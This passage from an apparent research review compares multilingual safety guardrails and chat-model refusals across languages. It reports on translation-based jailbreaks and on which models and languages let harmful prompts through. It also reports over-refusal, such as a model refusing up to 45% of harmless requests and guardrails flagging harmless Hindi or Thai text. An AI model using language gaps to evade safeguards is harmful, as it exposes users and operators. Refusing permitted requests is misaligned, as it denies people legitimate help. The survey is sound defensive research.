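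The best recent evidence on the chat models comes from Zhang, Patel and colleagues' *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026), where "guardrails" means the chat models' own refusals. They gave all of MultiJail, in ten languages, to 16 closed chat models from the GPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek families. Most were small, fast models such as GPT-4o mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. They ran each model at up to four levels of randomness, making 61 configurations, and repeated every prompt ten times in each, for about 1.9 million answers. GPT-5.2 judged whether the answers were safe. On a sample of 300, it agreed with one human evaluator 93% of the time and with another 97%.

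Between 2.3% and 28.1% of the answers were unsafe, depending on the configuration. English was the least safe language for 22 of the 61 configurations. Grok models gave unsafe answers to 22% of the English prompts but only 12% of the Bengali ones. Zhang and colleagues checked whether Grok hadn't understood the prompts in low-resource languages, but correcting for this changed the rates by less than one percentage point.

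The 22 configurations come from only six models. They consist of all 16 Grok configurations, all four DeepSeek ones and two of the five Claude ones. The GPT models mostly followed the older pattern and did worst in Swahili or Javanese. Zhang and colleagues have no explanation for the reversal.

To separate the possible causes of an unsafe answer, they used item response theory, a method that exam designers use to separate a student's ability from the difficulty of a question. Their model is

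P(safe answer) = σ(α[(θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ)])

where σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The first bracket describes the chat model, with θ for its overall safety and δ for how much that changes in a given language. The second describes the prompt: β is its difficulty in English, γ is the general effect of the language, and τ is whatever extra difficulty this prompt has in this language. The factor α measures how sharply the prompt separates safer chat models from less safe ones.

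Translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in τ, though it mattered more in extreme cases. In Bengali, for example, a question about stealing a car was mistranslated as one about warming a car up, and this prompt had one of the highest values of τ in the set.

These findings also matter for interpreting the guardrail scores, because the guardrails were tested on the same prompts. Native speakers rated 40 of 945 translations (4%) into Chinese, Thai and Bengali as poor or unintelligible. Errors at that rate could explain some of Llama Guard 3's 5-point loss of recall outside English, but very little of MD-Judge's 63-point loss.

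Some of the English prompts are questionable too. GPT-5.2 rated 45 of the 315 as benign or mostly harmless, so a guardrail may have been right to let those through. Those prompts probably aren't the main reason Llama Guard 3 misses a third of the English set, since its F1 there was still 80 after Kumar and colleagues had GPT-4o relabel the prompts.

Simply translating a harmful prompt is now a weak attack on many chat models. *Multilingual Jailbreaking of LLMs Using Low-Resource Languages* (Marx and Dunaiski, 2026) tested 47 MultiJail prompts in four African languages, and DeepSeek was the only model that gave harmful answers more than 10% of the time in any of them.

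Open chat models vary more. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) reports that the more permissive ones remain easier to attack outside English. Some of the stricter ones wrongly refuse many harmless requests. GPT-OSS-20B, for example, refused between 32% and 45% of harmless requests written to resemble harmful ones. Only a few models, such as Qwen3.5-27B on one of the two test sets, resisted attacks without refusing many harmless requests. A guardrail's misses outside English therefore matter most to operators of the permissive models, which are more likely to answer the prompts that get through.

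## How far have newer guardrails closed the gap?

The best guardrails of 2025 and 2026 catch much more harmful text outside English than Llama Guard 3 does. Most still do worse in other languages than in English, and some do far worse in Hindi and Thai. Developers have tried to close the gap with remedies such as more translated training data and written explanations, and the results give some evidence about its causes.

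### Llama Guard 4 and the cut-off for flagging

Llama Guard 4, which Meta released in April 2025, has 12 billion parameters and classifies images as well as text. Meta trained it on the data from Llama Guard 3 plus further multilingual examples, some written by people and some translated from English.

Those examples didn't improve its overall score outside English. Meta compared the two guardrails on an in-house test set and published the results on the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. It gives Llama Guard 4's scores and the change from Llama Guard 3, so Llama Guard 3's scores below are calculated by subtraction.

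| Guardrail | Language | Recall | False positive rate | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | English | 65% | 14% | 53 |
| Llama Guard 3 | Other languages | 45% | 4% | 51 |
| Llama Guard 4 | English | 69% | 11% | 61 |
| Llama Guard 4 | Other languages | 43% | 3% | 51 |

The F1 gap between English and other languages grew from 2 points for Llama Guard 3 to 10 for Llama Guard 4 because the newer model improved only in English. NVIDIA's *meta / llama-guard-4-12b*, a copy of Meta's model card, says that the guardrails were judging chatbot answers and that the other languages are the seven besides English that Llama Guard 3 supports. Llama Guard 3 scored far below the 94 and 86 that Meta reported for it in 2024, so this test set is probably much harder.

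Llama Guard 4 flags fewer harmful answers outside English, but also fewer harmless ones. Its cut-off for flagging may therefore be stricter in practice. Signal detection theory has a measure that separates the ability to tell two things apart from the readiness to raise an alarm:

d′ = z(recall) − z(false positive rate)

Here z converts a share into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve. A guardrail that flags at random has a d′ of 0. If the scores of harmful and harmless texts both follow normal curves of the same width, moving the cut-off doesn't change d′.

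For Llama Guard 4, d′ is about 1.7 both in English and in the other languages. By this estimate, the model separates harmful answers from harmless ones equally well in both, and the whole gap comes from the cut-off. The estimate is rough, because the percentages are rounded averages and the English answers may be easier or harder to classify than the others. But it suggests that an operator could recover much of the lost recall by lowering the cut-off outside English, though false alarms would then rise to about the English rate.

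In its advice on prompts with images, Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* describes the model as optimized for English text and leaves testing in other languages to developers.

### More training data in other languages

PolyGuard tests the simplest explanation for the gap, that guardrails are trained on too few safety examples in languages other than English. Kumar and colleagues trained three models on 1.91 million examples in 17 languages. About 1.47 million are machine translations of WildGuardMix, an English safety dataset, and the rest come from real conversations between people and chatbots.

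On PolyGuardPrompts, PolyGuard's own benchmark in the same 17 languages, the best PolyGuard model scores 87 on harmful prompts and Llama Guard 3 scores 68. On harmful answers, the two models score 74 and 66, respectively.

Much of that lead may come from training data that resembles the benchmark, which consists of translations from the test half of WildGuardMix. When Kumar and colleagues trained the same base model only on the real conversations, it averaged 65 on PolyGuardPrompts, compared with 84 when trained on the full data. On a group of outside multilingual benchmarks, both versions scored 75.

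PolyGuard's results on those outside benchmarks are mixed. Outside English, it scores 83 on RTP-LX, far above Llama Guard 3's 45, but 70 on Moderation, below Llama Guard 3's 74. Its RTP-LX score is still 8 points lower outside English than in English, so the extra data raised its scores there without narrowing the gap.

Training a guardrail on a language doesn't guarantee that it will reliably detect harmful text people write in that language. PolyGuard's training data included Thai but not Ukrainian, yet it flagged 46% of the toxic texts in a set of Thai tweets and 65% in a Ukrainian set. It flagged 85% in one English set. The three sets differ in content as well as language, so language may not explain all of the gap.

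Poor translation could also explain the gap, since Kumar and colleagues copied the English labels to the translations. But when they had people check 50 examples per language, verdicts on harm nearly always matched between the original and the translation. Agreement averaged 0.94 and was lowest in Japanese, at 0.76. The checkers rated the quality of the translations at 81 out of 100 on average.

Kumar and colleagues then trained a classifier to find bad translations, removed those from the training data and retrained PolyGuard. One version got worse on most tests, while another, with a different base model, improved. The researchers suggest that clumsy translations may resemble the messy text in some safety tests. The translation classifier was right only 82% of the time, so a better filter might still help, but the experiment provides no evidence that bad translations are PolyGuard's main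 limitation.

### Explanations and local wording

Yang and colleagues, the team from the 2024 study plus Shuo Li, built MrGuard with far less multilingual data. They wanted to improve transfer from English by training the guardrail to explain its verdicts. They proceeded in three steps:

1. They took about 30,000 labelled English prompts from the Aegis 2.0 dataset and had GPT-4o mini explain each label. It also translated 2,000 of the prompts into Arabic, Chinese, Russian and Spanish, and explained those labels both in English and in the target language. If it judged a translation differently from the English original, they discarded that example.
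2. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to produce the explanations and labels.
3. They continued with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out answers and a reward makes the better ones more likely. The prompts became progressively more local in wording.

For the third step, GPT-4o mini rewrote another 2,000 translated prompts with slang, local places and local foods. Yang and colleagues machine-translated each version back into English and measured how close its meaning was to the original. They put prompts with a similarity above 0.85 first, then those between 0.7 and 0.85, then the rest.

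MrGuard wrote several answers to each prompt. The reward for an answer depended on whether the label was correct and in the right format, and on how well a second model could judge the prompt with the help of the explanation. In the later stages, explanations in the prompt's own language earned extra. The training method, called GRPO, compares each answer with the others in its group:

A = (r − mean reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

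where r is the answer's own reward. Training makes answers with a positive A more likely and those with a negative A less likely.

The table gives F1 scores, first for the languages in MrGuard's training data (including English) and then for three languages outside it. WildChat contains prompts from real chatbot users, and Aya contains prompts that people wrote to provoke harmful answers.

| Guardrail | RTP-LX | WildChat | Aya | XSafety | MultiJail |
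|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MrGuard | 91 / 87 | 91 / 93 | 98 / 98 | 95 / 92 | 97 / 96 |
| GuardReasoner | 78 / 61 | 80 / 83 | 90 / 90 | 83 / 81 | 92 / 78 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 46 / 46 | 67 / 70 | 79 / 82 | 62 / 61 | 79 / 75 |
| Aegis-2.0 | 54 / 37 | 60 / 63 | 44 / 39 | 41 / 26 | 53 / 19 |

MrGuard loses at most 4 points in languages it wasn't trained on. But every prompt in Aya, XSafety and MultiJail counted as harmful, so those datasets can't show how often a guardrail flags harmless prompts. RTP-LX and WildChat are better evidence, and MrGuard clearly leads on both.

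Yang and colleagues also removed parts of the method to see what each contributed. Averaged over all eight languages, MrGuard scores 89 on RTP-LX, compared with 84 without reinforcement learning and 87 with reinforcement learning but no ordering by difficulty. The reward for explaining in the prompt's language made almost no difference to accuracy, but without it the model wrote its explanations mostly in English.

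MrGuard already had most of its advantage after fine-tuning. Aegis-2.0 uses the same base model and English seed data but no explanations or translations, and it averages about 47 on RTP-LX. Yang and colleagues didn't test explanations and translations separately. GuardReasoner, which trained on explanations entirely in English, averages about 72, which suggests that explanations account for a good part of the gain. But it also had four times as many English examples, which may explain some of the difference.

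Local rewriting lowers label quality. One native speaker per language rated samples from 0 (the safety label changed) to 2 (both the label and the meaning survived). Plain Arabic translations averaged 1.98, while the most localized Arabic versions averaged 1.32. In Russian, the average fell from 1.90 to 1.75.

### Training on 13 languages to cover 100

*CREST* relies on transfer between related languages. Its developers translated MultiJail into 100 languages and sorted the languages into eight groups by how similarly XLM-R, a small multilingual language model, represents them. They then fine-tuned XLM-R on translations of Aegis 2.0 into 13 well-resourced languages, one or two from each group.

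The developers tested the result on six English safety datasets, machine-translated into 11 languages outside the training data, including Hausa, Pashto and Javanese. The larger version averages 86 in English and 85 across the other 11 languages, and its lowest average is 83, in Icelandic.

The average understates the loss because some of the datasets contain only harmful prompts. On Aegis 2.0 and JBB-Behaviors, which also include harmless prompts, the guardrail loses about 4 points outside English. On RedTeam-2K, which contains only harmful requests, it scores slightly higher in the untrained languages than in English. We would expect this if it flags somewhat more prompts in those languages, harmful or not, since false positives can't lower the score on a dataset with no harmless prompts.

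In a smaller experiment, training only on Hindi, a larger related language, worked about as well for Sindhi and Assamese as training on those languages directly. The Hindi model scored 86 in Sindhi, the same as a model trained on Sindhi. In Assamese, the Hindi model scored 84 and a model trained on Assamese scored 85.

*CREST* used machine translation for both training and testing, which limits what these results can show. The larger version scored only 57 on Cultural Kaleidoscope, a set of culture-specific material that wasn't produced by translation, and *CREST* cites this score as a sign of the problem.

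### When the script itself looks unsafe

Extra training data can also teach a guardrail to flag harmless text. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a report from the company Astroware AI, describes an early version whose training data included translations of harmful prompts but not of harmless ones. Almost all the training text in non-Latin scripts was therefore harmful, and the model learned to treat the script itself as a sign of harm. It flagged the Chinese for "the weather is nice today" with near certainty.

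To remove this shortcut, Astroware paired each harmful English prompt with a harmless one that shared its topic and much of its vocabulary. For example, a request for help with arson might be paired with a question about how investigators detect it. Astroware then translated each pair into 46 other languages, so that a classifier could not infer the label from the script or the topic.

The table shows how the smaller of the two HaloGuard 1.0 models did on the prompts in PolyGuardPrompts.

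| Language | False positive rate | Harmful prompts missed | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 22% | 0.3% | 87 |
| Ten European languages | 16% | 1.0% | 90 |
| Chinese, Japanese and Korean | 23% | 1.4% | 86 |
| Arabic | 23% | 2.0% | 86 |
| Thai | 63% | 8.7% | 67 |
| Hindi | 69% | 5.8% | 66 |

*HaloGuard 1.0* calls the fix only partial, because the false alarm rate in every group is far above the 4.3% the model reached in English on other tests. But the English rate on this benchmark is also 22%. The rates for Chinese, Japanese, Korean and Arabic are almost the same, so a non-Latin script no longer seems to raise the unsafe score by itself.

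In Hindi and Thai, by contrast, the model flags about two-thirds of harmless prompts. A version five times larger still flags 61% and 53%. Astroware attributes this to an unusually small share of harmful examples in the training data for South and Southeast Asian languages. But in its own figures those shares are 29% and 30%, higher than the 25% for Chinese, Japanese and Korean, where the model did much better, so the cause must be something else. Bad translations in the benchmark probably don't explain the Hindi result, since Kumar and colleagues' checkers rated the Hindi translations the best of all 16 languages.

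### Where guardrails stand in late 2026

*HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and S, 2026) contains the broadest recent comparison, which combines published scores on PolyGuardPrompts with the paper's own. These are F1 scores averaged over all 17 languages, including English. Scores with an asterisk come from a slightly different version of the test and are only roughly comparable. GPT-OSS-Safeguard, from OpenAI, and Shieldstral, released in 2026, are both open guardrails.

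| Guardrail | Parameters | Harmful prompts | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| HaloGuard 1.0 | 4 billion | 88 | – |
| HaloGuard 2.0-Poly | 0.8 billion | – | 83 |
| PolyGuard | 7 billion | 87 | 74 |
| Shieldstral | 3 billion | 85* | 78* |
| Qwen3Guard | 8 billion | 84* | 78 |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard | 20 billion | 83* | 80* |
| WildGuard | 7 billion | 73* | 64 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 8 billion | 68 | 66 |
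| Llama Guard 4 | 12 billion | 62* | 53 |

Several guardrails now beat Llama Guard 3 by 15 points or more on prompts and by 12 or more on answers. Model size makes little difference here, and Llama Guard 4 does worse than Llama Guard 3. Every guardrail scored on both prompts and answers does worse on answers.

HaloGuard 2.0-Poly's lead on answers is less impressive than it looks. Lenin and colleagues first trained the guardrail on PolyGuard's data, which comes from the same source as the benchmark, and it scored 65, slightly below Llama Guard 3. They then generated corrective examples modelled on its failures on that benchmark, which raised its score to 83. They checked that none of the benchmark's prompt and answer pairs appeared in PolyGuard's training data, but the guardrail would probably score lower on new material.

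Even with that help, the guardrail performs unevenly across languages. On answers, it scores 87 in English, 86 on average in the ten European languages, 83 in Arabic, 83 for Chinese, Japanese and Korean as a group, 74 in Thai and 64 in Hindi. It misses 22% of harmful answers in Hindi, compared with 5% in English, and its false positive rate is 13% in Hindi, compared with 5% in English. A different cut-off can't fix both errors at once, so the guardrail is worse at telling harmful answers from harmless ones in Hindi.

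HaloGuard 1.0 and 2.0-Poly had different training data, but both build on Qwen3.5 and both are weakest in Hindi and Thai. The base model may therefore be part of the cause.

### Low-resource languages

PolyGuardPrompts leaves out low-resource languages such as Bengali and Swahili, so a high average on it is weak evidence of how well a guardrail works in them. Kumar and colleagues didn't extend PolyGuard to such languages because they lacked good enough multilingual models.

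The available results are uneven. The drop in Qwen3Guard's performance in less common languages depends heavily on whether borderline prompts count as unsafe. *CREST*'s larger model averages 84 in Hausa, only 2 points below English. But it scores 7 points lower in Hausa than in English on both Aegis 2.0 and JBB-Behaviors, and 5 points higher on RedTeam-2K, so it probably raises more false alarms in Hausa.

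Astroware's attempt to produce training data in seven African languages shows why progress is slow. One translation model produced repetitive loops in more than 27% of its Yoruba output. Another refused to translate a prompt into Swahili. Because the refusal was in Swahili, an English keyword filter missed it, and it entered the data as a harmless example. In a trial with Amharic, an automatic check that translations had kept their harmful intent rejected 29 of 30 that a manual review found accurate. Astroware switched that check off for Amharic, Hausa and Yoruba. HaloGuard 1.0's results by language group don't include any African language.
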